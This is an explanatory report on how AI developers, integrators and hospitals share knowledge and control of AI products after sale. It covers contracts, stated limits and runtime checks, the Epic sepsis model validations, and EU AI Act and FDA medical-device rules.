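# Controlling where AI products are used after they are sold

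## What a developer knows and controls when an AI product is sold

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell much of it to other companies, which put it in their own products and sell those. The company that built the AI may not know which hospital, vehicle or army ends up using it. Yet the product's safety depends heavily on where it is used. A transcription error that wastes a minute of an office worker's time can, in a hospital, put the wrong dose in a patient's record. Controlling use after sale means keeping a product, as far as possible, in the settings where it works, and correcting problems when it fails or is used elsewhere.

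The developer is the company that builds the AI model or product and first supplies it. An integrator builds the developer's model into its own product and sells that product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital or an army. The deployment context consists of the people affected, the task, the equipment around the product and the supervision. Legal texts divide this chain differently. In the European Union's AI Act, "provider" covers developers, as well as any integrator that sells an AI system under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*).

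Nobody has a complete map of who supplies whom. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 makers of large models and searched press releases, news and company blogs from November 2022 onwards. The roughly 13,000 documents they collected link about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 excluding those that appear only once or twice. The data don't include private deals.

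### From the developer to the patient

Suppose a developer trains a speech-to-text model that also follows written instructions, such as to use British spelling, leave out small talk, or format the text as a letter. The developer has tested the model on phone calls, lectures and meetings. It knows which accents raise the error rate and that during long silences the model sometimes produces words nobody spoke. It has never tested the model in a hospital because, as far as it knows, it has no hospital customers.

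The developer has a customer that sells software to hospitals. This integrator adds a list of drug names, writes instructions for turning a consultation into a clinical note, and connects the product to the patient record. The integrator knows that the product is medical, but the developer may see only an account name and a volume of requests. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, found few if any checks on who the customers of such services were or what they intended to do. Checks have since become more common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists customer vetting among the measures that developers use. But vetting the integrator does not reveal which hospitals it sells to.

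Who can still change the model after a sale depends on how the developer supplied it. Under hosted delivery, customers send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls, so the developer can alter it or switch it off. A delivered copy runs on computers the developer does not control, so a correction reaches it only if someone there installs it. With open weights, anyone can download the model's numerical parameters and run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such a release as irreversible and its safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

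The hospital that buys the integrator's product knows which clinics will use it, how noisy the rooms are, and whether a doctor reads each note before signing it. It can retrain staff, change the procedure or stop using the product. It cannot change the model, and it may never have heard about the invented words, since that warning had to pass through the integrator. The hospital also doesn't know everything about how AI is used on its own wards. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, give the example of a tablet whose software update adds an AI-enhanced keyboard, so that someone filling in patient records does not realise that AI is now shaping the entries. Staff can also start using a tool bought for outpatient clinics in the emergency department, where several people talk at once, without the hospital noticing.

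The patient heard the conversation and so can judge the note well, but may never see the note or learn that software wrote it. The patient can change nothing. Sheh and Geappen observe more generally that the people at the end of the chain tend to carry the most risk but know the least about it and have the least control over it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split of knowledge, calling the integrator the "deployer" and the hospital the "user". Developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while hospitals and banks know how they use the models but may not know how the models fail. Integrators adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and technically weaker than the developer. A company may understand little about others only one or two steps away, a limit that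 Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

This problem gets worse over time because the product keeps changing after it is sold. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a hypothetical update to a voice-to-text model that improves overall accuracy but makes the model worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. Another company's model uses the resulting records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its ratings become unreliable, and doctors respond less to some high-risk patients. Several hospitals then drop the sepsis product, whose maker may not even know that the voice-to-text company exists.

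In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) define this loss of control formally. In a chain of two companies, the finished product is *h*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the recording, *f* is the developer's model and *h* is everything the integrator does with the model's output. Control is "dispersed" if the developer can replace *f* with some *f′* for which no new *h′* restores the product's old behaviour. This can easily happen. If the new model writes "fifty" when some speakers say "fifteen", the text no longer shows which number they said, and no later step that works from the text alone can reliably recover it. The integrator can ask for the old version or find another supplier. Hopkins and colleagues do not consider such chains harmful in themselves, because dividing the work lowers costs and lets each company specialise.

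### Why a general-purpose model is harder to follow

The maker of a blood glucose meter may not know which clinic bought it, but knows the clinic will use it to measure glucose. Developers of AI built for a single task have much of the same advantage. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why, using police technology such as face matching as an example. The developer first defines the task, then gathers examples with known right answers and trains the system to bring its output closer to those answers. Measuring the error rate then takes almost no extra work, and the developer can break it down by age or ethnicity. Findings from one police force carry over to the next because the task stays the same.

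A general-purpose model has no fixed task and attempts whatever someone can describe in words. Relins and Birks point out that each further application requires only a new prompt, the instruction given to the model. There is no engineering project that might have alerted the developer. Resale then hides many of these applications, since one integrator's account can serve hundreds of hospitals or none.

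The model's behaviour also depends on instructions that the developer did not write. In many products the developer and the integrator each add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the person using the product never sees. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested how much the placement of information matters. They gave six commercial models details drawn from 50 demographic descriptors, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and asked the models to describe groups of people and rank them for resources. With the details in the system prompt, all six models produced more biased descriptions, and the rankings could move further from the baseline. Newer models may show a smaller effect. Even so, a developer who tests the model without the integrator's instructions is testing a somewhat different product.

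According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), safety tests usually examine isolated prompts and answers, and their scores often fail to predict how a product performs in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the same weakness in benchmarks, which miss risks from new domains and tasks.

Such a product can still be tested if the integrator fixes the instructions and offers a single function, because the model then has a specific task again. Relins and Birks are not persuaded. They argue that a model's tendencies carry over into every tool built on it, and that tailored packaging can make a tool look narrower than it is. Whether the speech product can be tested probably depends on the function. Anyone with a careful human transcript can count the wrong words, but whether a one-page letter keeps what mattered from a twenty-minute consultation is partly a matter of judgement, and there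 is no single correct letter to compare it with.

A developer that does not know its customers is still expected to anticipate how they might use its product. A product's intended use is the purpose the developer states in its labels, claims and instructions. Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against those instructions but that the developer could reasonably have expected. The AI Act's definition includes misuse that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. A company selling speech-to-text software can expect somebody to dictate patient notes, even if it does not know which hospital will use the product. But it cannot work out from its own office which microphone will be used, what accents are common on a particular ward, or whether anyone will check the result.

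### Four means of control and two continuing duties

A developer can state the limits of use, build limits into the product, write them into a contract, or refuse to sell. Each option relies on someone or something outside the developer's organization.

| Means | What the speech-to-text developer might do | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Give the conditions it has tested, and require a clinician to read every note | The integrator passes the conditions on, and hospital staff follow them |
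| Technical limits | Block unapproved accounts, or disable summaries of medical recordings | The developer still runs the model, or nobody removes the block |
| Contract | Forbid use on emergency calls, and oblige the integrator to forbid it too | The developer learns of a breach and is willing to act on it |
| Refusal to sell | Turn down a buyer that will not describe its customers | The buyer cannot get the same model from a reseller |

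In some fields, the stated limits on a product's use help decide which laws apply. Contracts often refer to a separate acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only under certain conditions. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains that this suits the vendor, which can change the policy on its own but needs the customer's agreement to change the contract.

The usual advice is to combine measures so that one catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this defence in depth and stresses that the layers should be independent. In a chain of resale they often are not. Stated limits and contract terms both reach the hospital through the integrator, so both fail if the integrator files the documents without acting on them.

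A developer still has two duties after the sale. One is post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence on how the product performs in use. The other is to act on known defects, which are faults that the developer has learned of and that remain in products in use. CMS's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists both duties for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, along with reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The EU has since postponed the requirements for one large group of these systems, the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system that is still in the supply chain, from recall, which applies to systems that deployers already have and can mean disabling them.

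Both duties are hard to fulfill when the developer doesn't know who uses its product. If the speech-to-text developer discovers that its model confuses two drug names, it cannot warn hospitals it doesn't know about. It has to ask the integrator for a list of them or ask the integrator to warn them.

### Whether the vendor or the customer should decide

There are serious arguments for leaving these decisions to the customer. The hospital knows its patients and staff, and a doctor is responsible for the individual patient in a way that no software company is. A ban written for the average customer may block a use that would help in a particular clinic, and TechTarget warns that subjective views of risk can lead to excessive restrictions.

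England's National Health Service (NHS) already leaves much of the decision to the customer. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes one standard for developers (DCB0129) and another for adopting organisations (DCB0160), each with its own risk assessment. The adopting organisation has to examine how it will use the system in its own setting and what local risks follow, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. For products that turn speech into clinical notes, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* also leaves NHS organisations responsible for safe and appropriate deployment.

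Governments can also question why a vendor's terms of service should settle what a public body may lawfully do. A ministry answers to a legislature, to courts and, in a democracy, to voters, while a vendor answers mainly to its owners. The industry's concentration strengthens this objection. Cen and colleagues worry that a few companies can set the terms of access for everyone else, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* adds that model suppliers may impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. A company that does this while tightly restricting its customers is poorly placed to protect the public interest.

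The argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks, because a safe decision requires knowing how the model fails as well as knowing the ward. The developer has that knowledge of the model, and the English rules reflect this by giving hospitals the right to request the manufacturer's safety case report. The report covers the risks identified, the controls built in and, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service notes, any controls that the manufacturer has transferred to the hospital. Without it, the local assessment would be largely guesswork. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control, so a developer cannot shed responsibility by naming the customer as the owner. The customer is also seldom deciding only for itself, because patients bear the results of the hospital's choice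 as much as the developer's.

So it seems better for the developer to judge, mainly from its own evidence, whether the model is accurate enough for a task, and for the hospital to judge mainly whether a particular ward has the staff and procedures to use it safely. The first judgment is the same whoever the customer is, since a government's authority does not make the model transcribe a drug name more accurately. More information would not settle the argument about authority. An elected government has a claim to choose among lawful purposes that a vendor lacks, but that claim alone does not oblige any particular company to supply the means. The hard disagreement is over lawful uses that the model performs well but the developer does not want to serve.

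## Stating where the product may and may not be used

Once a developer has judged which tasks its model performs well enough, it has to state the product's limits in terms that customers can apply. Conditions on the customer's rooms and staff work better than a list of permitted and forbidden places, because even a customer the developer has never heard of can check whether it meets them. A list of places can exclude harmless uses and allow risky ones. For a dictation product, "not for hospitals" would rule out dictating a letter about the hospital car park, while "for office use" would allow it in an office where a surgeon's secretary types up operation notes.

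The speech-to-text developer might write that it tested the model on recordings of one or two people speaking English, with the microphone on the desk between them. It might add that it has not measured errors in drug names, and that someone who was in the room must read the text before anyone acts on it. These conditions are called assumptions of use, and the developer's safety claims hold only if the assumptions are true where the product is deployed. An assumption is useful if a customer could discover that it is false, and "appropriate settings with suitable oversight" is too vague for that.

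It also helps to describe what happens when a condition isn't met. With three people talking at once, the model might drop a few words, or it might attribute the patient's symptoms to the patient's husband. A clinic that knew which to expect could decide whether to keep relatives out of the recording.

### Methods from cars and medical software

A company that makes a control chip for brakes sells it to many car makers, and often designs it before any of them has designed the car. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such parts "safety elements out of context" and has a procedure for them. The supplier assumes what the chip will do in the vehicle, which failures would be dangerous, and how strictly the design must guard against them, on a scale from A to D. From these assumptions it derives safety requirements for the chip and for the rest of the car. For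 example, a separate circuit might have to cut the power within ten milliseconds if the chip stops responding. The supplier then builds the chip, tests it against its requirements, and gives the car makers the assumptions along with the evidence.

The car maker, as integrator, must check each of the supplier's assumptions against its own safety analysis of the real vehicle. If the real circuit takes fifty milliseconds, the car maker can speed it up, ask for a different chip, or show by analysis that fifty milliseconds is still safe. It cannot ignore the mismatch, because the supplier's evidence covers only the imagined car.

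*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) argues for keeping machine-learning components under this same standard, since they are software modules that have to work with the car's other safety-related parts. However, the assumptions for these components are harder to write. A chip supplier can give a time in milliseconds, but a speech developer who assumes that conversations will resemble the test recordings has no single number to give. The developer has to describe the resemblance through things a hospital can observe, such as accents, noise and the number of speakers.

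IEC 62304, the standard for medical software development, uses the term software of unknown provenance (SOUP) for components whose makers may never have considered medical use. According to *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021), the manufacturer of the medical product specifies what the component must do, how well, and on what hardware. The manufacturer also plans how to integrate and test the component and manage its risks, and keeps a register of all such components in the product. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) adds that the manufacturer must consider how a failure of the component could endanger someone, and must review any published list of its known faults. The same duties apply in full if the manufacturer treats a cloud platform as SOUP, so they could presumably apply to a hosted AI model too.

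This arrangement works even when the developer has written nothing about medicine. But a manufacturer can read a list of faults only if the developer publishes one, and recording the version is of little use if the developer changes a hosted model without notice. A developer can therefore help medical customers it doesn't know about by giving each version a fixed name and publishing that version's known faults.

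In automated driving, engineers state a system's limits as its operational design domain, the conditions under which it can operate safely. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists typical conditions: the type of road, the density and speed of traffic, weather and light, and whether the area has been mapped. Engineers write down the domain and use it to choose test scenarios, so that they test a system meant for motorways in situations that occur on motorways. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that the domain matters most at automation Levels 3 to 5, because the system then carries out the whole driving task.

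The product can check some of these limits while it runs. A car can compare its position with a map and keep its automated driving features off on the wrong road. The plaintiffs in the Tesla Autopilot case, who won a verdict against the company in 2025, argued that Tesla should have done this. Speech software could count voices and measure background noise, and block the drafting of a note when the recording falls outside what the developer tested. It could not detect whether the doctor had really read the note, so that condition would have to remain a written one.

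Even a condition that the product can measure may be the wrong one to set. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. The limits they write for the whole system may therefore not match the limits of the data the model learned from. For example, a car can be on a dry motorway in daylight, as its stated limits require, while a low sun produces camera images unlike any in the training data.

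### Why the same test can work in one clinic and fail in another

How common the illness is among patients is one condition of use that developers can quantify. For example, a test might have 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have the illness, and 95% specificity, meaning that it does not flag 95% of those who don't. If a specialist clinic uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 20%, or 2,000, have the illness, the test correctly flags 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 8,000, or 400. About 82% of the 2,200 flagged patients have the illness.

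Now a general clinic uses the same test on 10,000 patients, of whom 1%, or 100, have the condition. The test finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of the alarms are true. Nothing in the software has changed. In general, with prevalence *p* (the share of patients who have the condition),

share of true alarms = 0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

Half the alarms are true at a prevalence of about 5.3%, where the two terms in the denominator are equal. The developer could print that figure in the instructions, and a clinic could compare it with the prevalence in its own records. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. It may be acceptable if a nurse takes another blood sample and unacceptable if the patient goes straight to surgery.

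This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, but the history of a widely used sepsis alarm suggests that they often vary.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a cohort study that compared the model's scores with hospital patients' outcomes. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the main results. The probability that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, known as the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were true.

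External validations of this first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version triggered the alarms while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate.

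The alarms still varied a great deal. The table shows each site at the score that catches 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | Specificity | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

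Alarms were less reliable at Michigan than at MetroHealth because the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's visits without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. This outweighed the effect of Michigan's higher rate of sepsis, which was more than twice MetroHealth's and would by itself have made its alarms more reliable. Michigan would also have missed more than four in ten cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. No figure that Epic could print in a manual would have suited all four. Epic could instead state a procedure in which each hospital runs the model silently on its own patients, chooses a threshold from the results, and only then switches on the alarms.

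Wong and colleagues recommend such local checks, and note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without them. The study also shows that a sensible limit can exclude patients who have sepsis. Epic advised disregarding scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because early scores were unstable. Depending on the site, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and so fell outside the limit. A hospital that follows the advice needs another way to detect these patients. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

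### What a written exclusion does under the EU AI Act

In Europe the developer's description of its product also has legal effects. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as described in the developer's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Even if the manual forbids a use, the provider of a high-risk system must still assess the risks of that use if it is reasonably foreseeable.

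The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult for a developer to keep a system out of the high-risk class with a sentence in its terms of service. If a developer presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Stating an exclusion is not enough if the developer's examples or positioning promote the excluded use. The Commission wants limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. The guidelines are not binding, and the draft was open for comment until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

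If a developer honestly describes its system as a general office tool and a customer uses it for something else, Article 25 of the AI Act determines who has the provider's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company can change the purpose without modifying the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system by connecting to a general-purpose system and having it produce a ranked shortlist from a job description and a batch of CVs.

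It is less clear what happens when a company buys the same system as an assistant for all its staff and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the series of papers, but the worry seems reasonable. A firm that has bought a writing assistant could not realistically carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. But a high threshold would leave applicants with little protection from a practice that can affect them much as a purpose-built tool would.

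The original developer stops being the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate with the new provider by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The 2026 simplification law listed these items and made breaches of the duty punishable by fines.

However, the duty to cooperate does not apply if the developer has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Anyone who makes that change anyway still takes on all the provider's duties but has no right to the developer's documentation. The statement does not prevent the change or make it unlawful under Article 25.

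That is fair to a developer that never wanted the business. It may deter careful customers, who can see that the assessment will be very hard to complete without the documents, but careless ones may go ahead anyway with less information about how the model fails. A developer that wants to exclude high-risk uses and still reduce harm can make the statement and also publish the model's failure modes.

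The statement probably has less force than it seems to. The exception covers only the duties in Article 25(2). Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and help it will give, and that paragraph contains no opt-out by declaration. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers who find these duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk customers, including those in medicine. If the developer's own marketing promoted the high-risk use, an authority could also conclude that the system was high-risk from the start and that the developer had been its provider all along, despite the statement.

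None of this applies yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates for the high-risk rules, including Article 25:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which is the route for AI in medical devices

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public hospital could therefore use an unchanged older system for some time before these rules apply to it, although medical device law applies in the meantime.

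### How written limits fail

Lawyers have an incentive to exclude as many uses as possible, which can lead to exclusions too broad for customers to take seriously. "Not for any use in which an error could cause harm" would rule out most of what customers buy speech software for, including taking the minutes of a meeting about fire safety. Customers learn to ignore such an exclusion, and they may then ignore the narrower warning beside it that the model outputs words during long silences. A hospital also can't learn from the broad exclusion what would have to change for its use to become acceptable. If the developer has never tested the model on drug names, stating that would be more useful.

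Marketing can unintentionally undermine an exclusion, because one department writes the terms and another collects the success stories. The terms of a dictation product might exclude medical use while its advertisement shows a doctor dictating at a bedside, because that makes a better picture than a clerk taking minutes. The integrator's buyer sees the advertisement and probably never reads the terms. To prevent this, the person responsible for the stated limits also needs to review advertisements and sales demonstrations, with the authority to reject them.

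The hardest failure to notice occurs when an assumption was true when checked but later became false. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses A's rating to set its alarm limits, which are looser for low-risk patients to reduce false alarms for nurses. A's vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data. The update makes A more accurate for elderly patients and follows a change plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it probably does not count as a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" rating now covers a different group of patients from the one C's vendor tested on, so C may perform worse even though C itself has not changed.

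Neither vendor has broken its own stated limits. System C's vendor could have stated in the instructions that its alarm settings assume a particular version of System A, and the hospital could have repeated its checks when that version changed. Without that statement, the hospital has little reason to test System C after an update to System A.

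## Deciding whether a medical use is allowed

In medicine, what a seller writes about its product helps determine whether the product needs official authorisation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and these can include software. The legal definition of a device covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. A product that uses a speech model to detect strokes from slurred speech is therefore a device, while the same model sold for taking minutes is not. Containing AI does not by itself make a product a device, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's current thinking. The FDA looks at each function separately, so some of a product's functions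 can be devices when others are not.

### How the FDA infers what a seller intends

The FDA can decide that a product is intended for medical use even if the seller denies it. Under its regulation on intended use, the agency looks for the seller's "objective intent", which it can infer from labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the design of the product and the circumstances of sale. Suppose the speech integrator's website describes a general dictation tool, but the software has a button marked "suggest diagnosis" and the sales team demonstrates it to cardiologists. The FDA could reasonably conclude that the integrator intends the software for diagnosis.

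Knowing about a use is weaker evidence of intent than promoting it. Since 2021 the regulation has stated that a company's knowledge that healthcare providers use a lawfully marketed device in a new way does not, by itself, show that the company intends that use. Without this rule, companies would have a reason not to find out what their customers do. But the rule covers only lawfully marketed devices and use by healthcare providers, so it gives much less assurance to a chatbot company that knows patients are asking its product for diagnoses.

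### The guidances of 6 January 2026

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several types of health software from the definition of a medical device. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidances on how it interprets those exemptions, one on clinical decision support (software that helps a clinician decide) and one on general wellness products. Guidance does not bind anyone, but companies plan around it. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), describes it as unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. It also notes that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

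Decision support software is exempt if it meets all four of the statutory criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
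3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, software that reads X-rays or heart traces remains subject to the device rules, however well it explains its conclusions. Software that relies only on discrete measurements generally still qualifies for the exemption, according to the law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The training provider CITI Program gives typical examples that meet the third criterion, including drug interaction alerts and lists of treatment options.

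The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated such software as directing the doctor's decision instead of supporting it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency was adding conditions not in the statute. The FDA has kept its overall approach but now exercises "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA still regards this software as a device but does not intend to apply the device requirements to it. The agency can reverse this policy without a change in the law.

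An integrator that relies on the promise must be confident that only one option is appropriate. This is feasible for a program that follows a fixed guideline but much harder for a language model, which writes a new answer to each question.

The exemption still doesn't cover software for urgent decisions. A doctor who has minutes to decide whether a patient is having a stroke can't check the software's reasoning first, so the software doesn't meet the fourth criterion. Time pressure also worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

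FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and whether a product qualifies depends partly on how its claims are worded. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that this "may help living well with anxiety", but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. A product also falls outside the policy if its labels, advertising, user interface or functions refer to specific diseases, give treatment guidance or prompt specific clinical action. It may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

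Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' data into personal wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

### One product under US and EU rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the intended purpose. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it, and lifestyle software is not a device. But the EU has no counterpart to the American exemption for decision support. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Philips software function that checked prescriptions against a patient's own data for interactions and excessive doses was a medical device. In the US, a similar alert can fall outside the definition.

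The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III in order of rising risk. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The AI Act will add further duties for such products in 2028.

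Suppose the speech integrator adds functions to its note-taking product one at a time.

| Function | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation word for word | Not a device | Not a device |
| Lists possible diagnoses for the doctor, with the guideline passages behind each one | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Recommends one treatment to the doctor | Device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules if only that treatment is appropriate and the other criteria hold | Device, class IIa or higher |
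| Analyses the sound of a cough for signs of pneumonia | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Warns emergency staff of a possible stroke | Device | Device, probably class III |
| Tells the patient which illness is likely | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |

In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends on who receives the advice, how quickly that person must act and whether the software analyses words or signals. In the EU, the integrator needs a certificate as soon as the product helps with a diagnosis, and how demanding the assessment is depends on the possible harm. The last function is a device in the US because the exemption covers only advice to healthcare professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software meant for patients and caregivers.

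Summarising consultations is harder to classify than any of these functions. Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. But in the UK, NHS England expects products that use generative AI to summarise consultations to be registered as medical devices, in at least the lowest class.

### The manufacturer and the authorised use

The EU's device rules, like the AI Act, place the manufacturer's duties on the company that sells the device under its own name, or on one that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market. The FDA similarly holds the company that seeks authorisation responsible for the finished product. For the note-taking product, the integrator has these duties, and the speech developer is only a supplier. The developer becomes a manufacturer if it markets its own model for diagnosis.

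The integrator may know too little about the developer's model to fulfil these duties. The FDA suggested a partial remedy in a discussion paper on generative AI published on 18 August 2026. Developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model with the agency, including its known limitations, failure modes and test results for different groups of patients. Integrators could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA, but not the drug company, how it makes the capsule.

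Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the integrator would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A developer has little reason to file, since it takes work and mostly helps its customers, though it could attract medical customers who would otherwise choose a more open supplier. Hospitals and doctors want more than voluntary help. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

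An authorisation covers a particular product for a particular use. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications for clearance. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. The clearance does not cover the same model giving advice without the protocol.

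The US health department nonetheless told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative AI devices. The two accounts may differ only over whether UpDoc's product counts as a generative AI device. An FDA pilot called TEMPO also lets some companies supply their products to patients without prior authorisation while they collect data. One of these companies, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

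### What a doctor may do but a seller may not promote

US law lets doctors use a lawfully marketed device for any condition, within a genuine doctor–patient relationship. Using it outside its authorised purpose is called off-label use. For example, a cardiologist might use a heart-rhythm program authorised for adults on a seventeen-year-old. The doctor must still meet the profession's standard of care, and the hospital may have stricter rules. Europe's device regulation also mainly covers what manufacturers sell and claim, and national law governs most of doctors' decisions.

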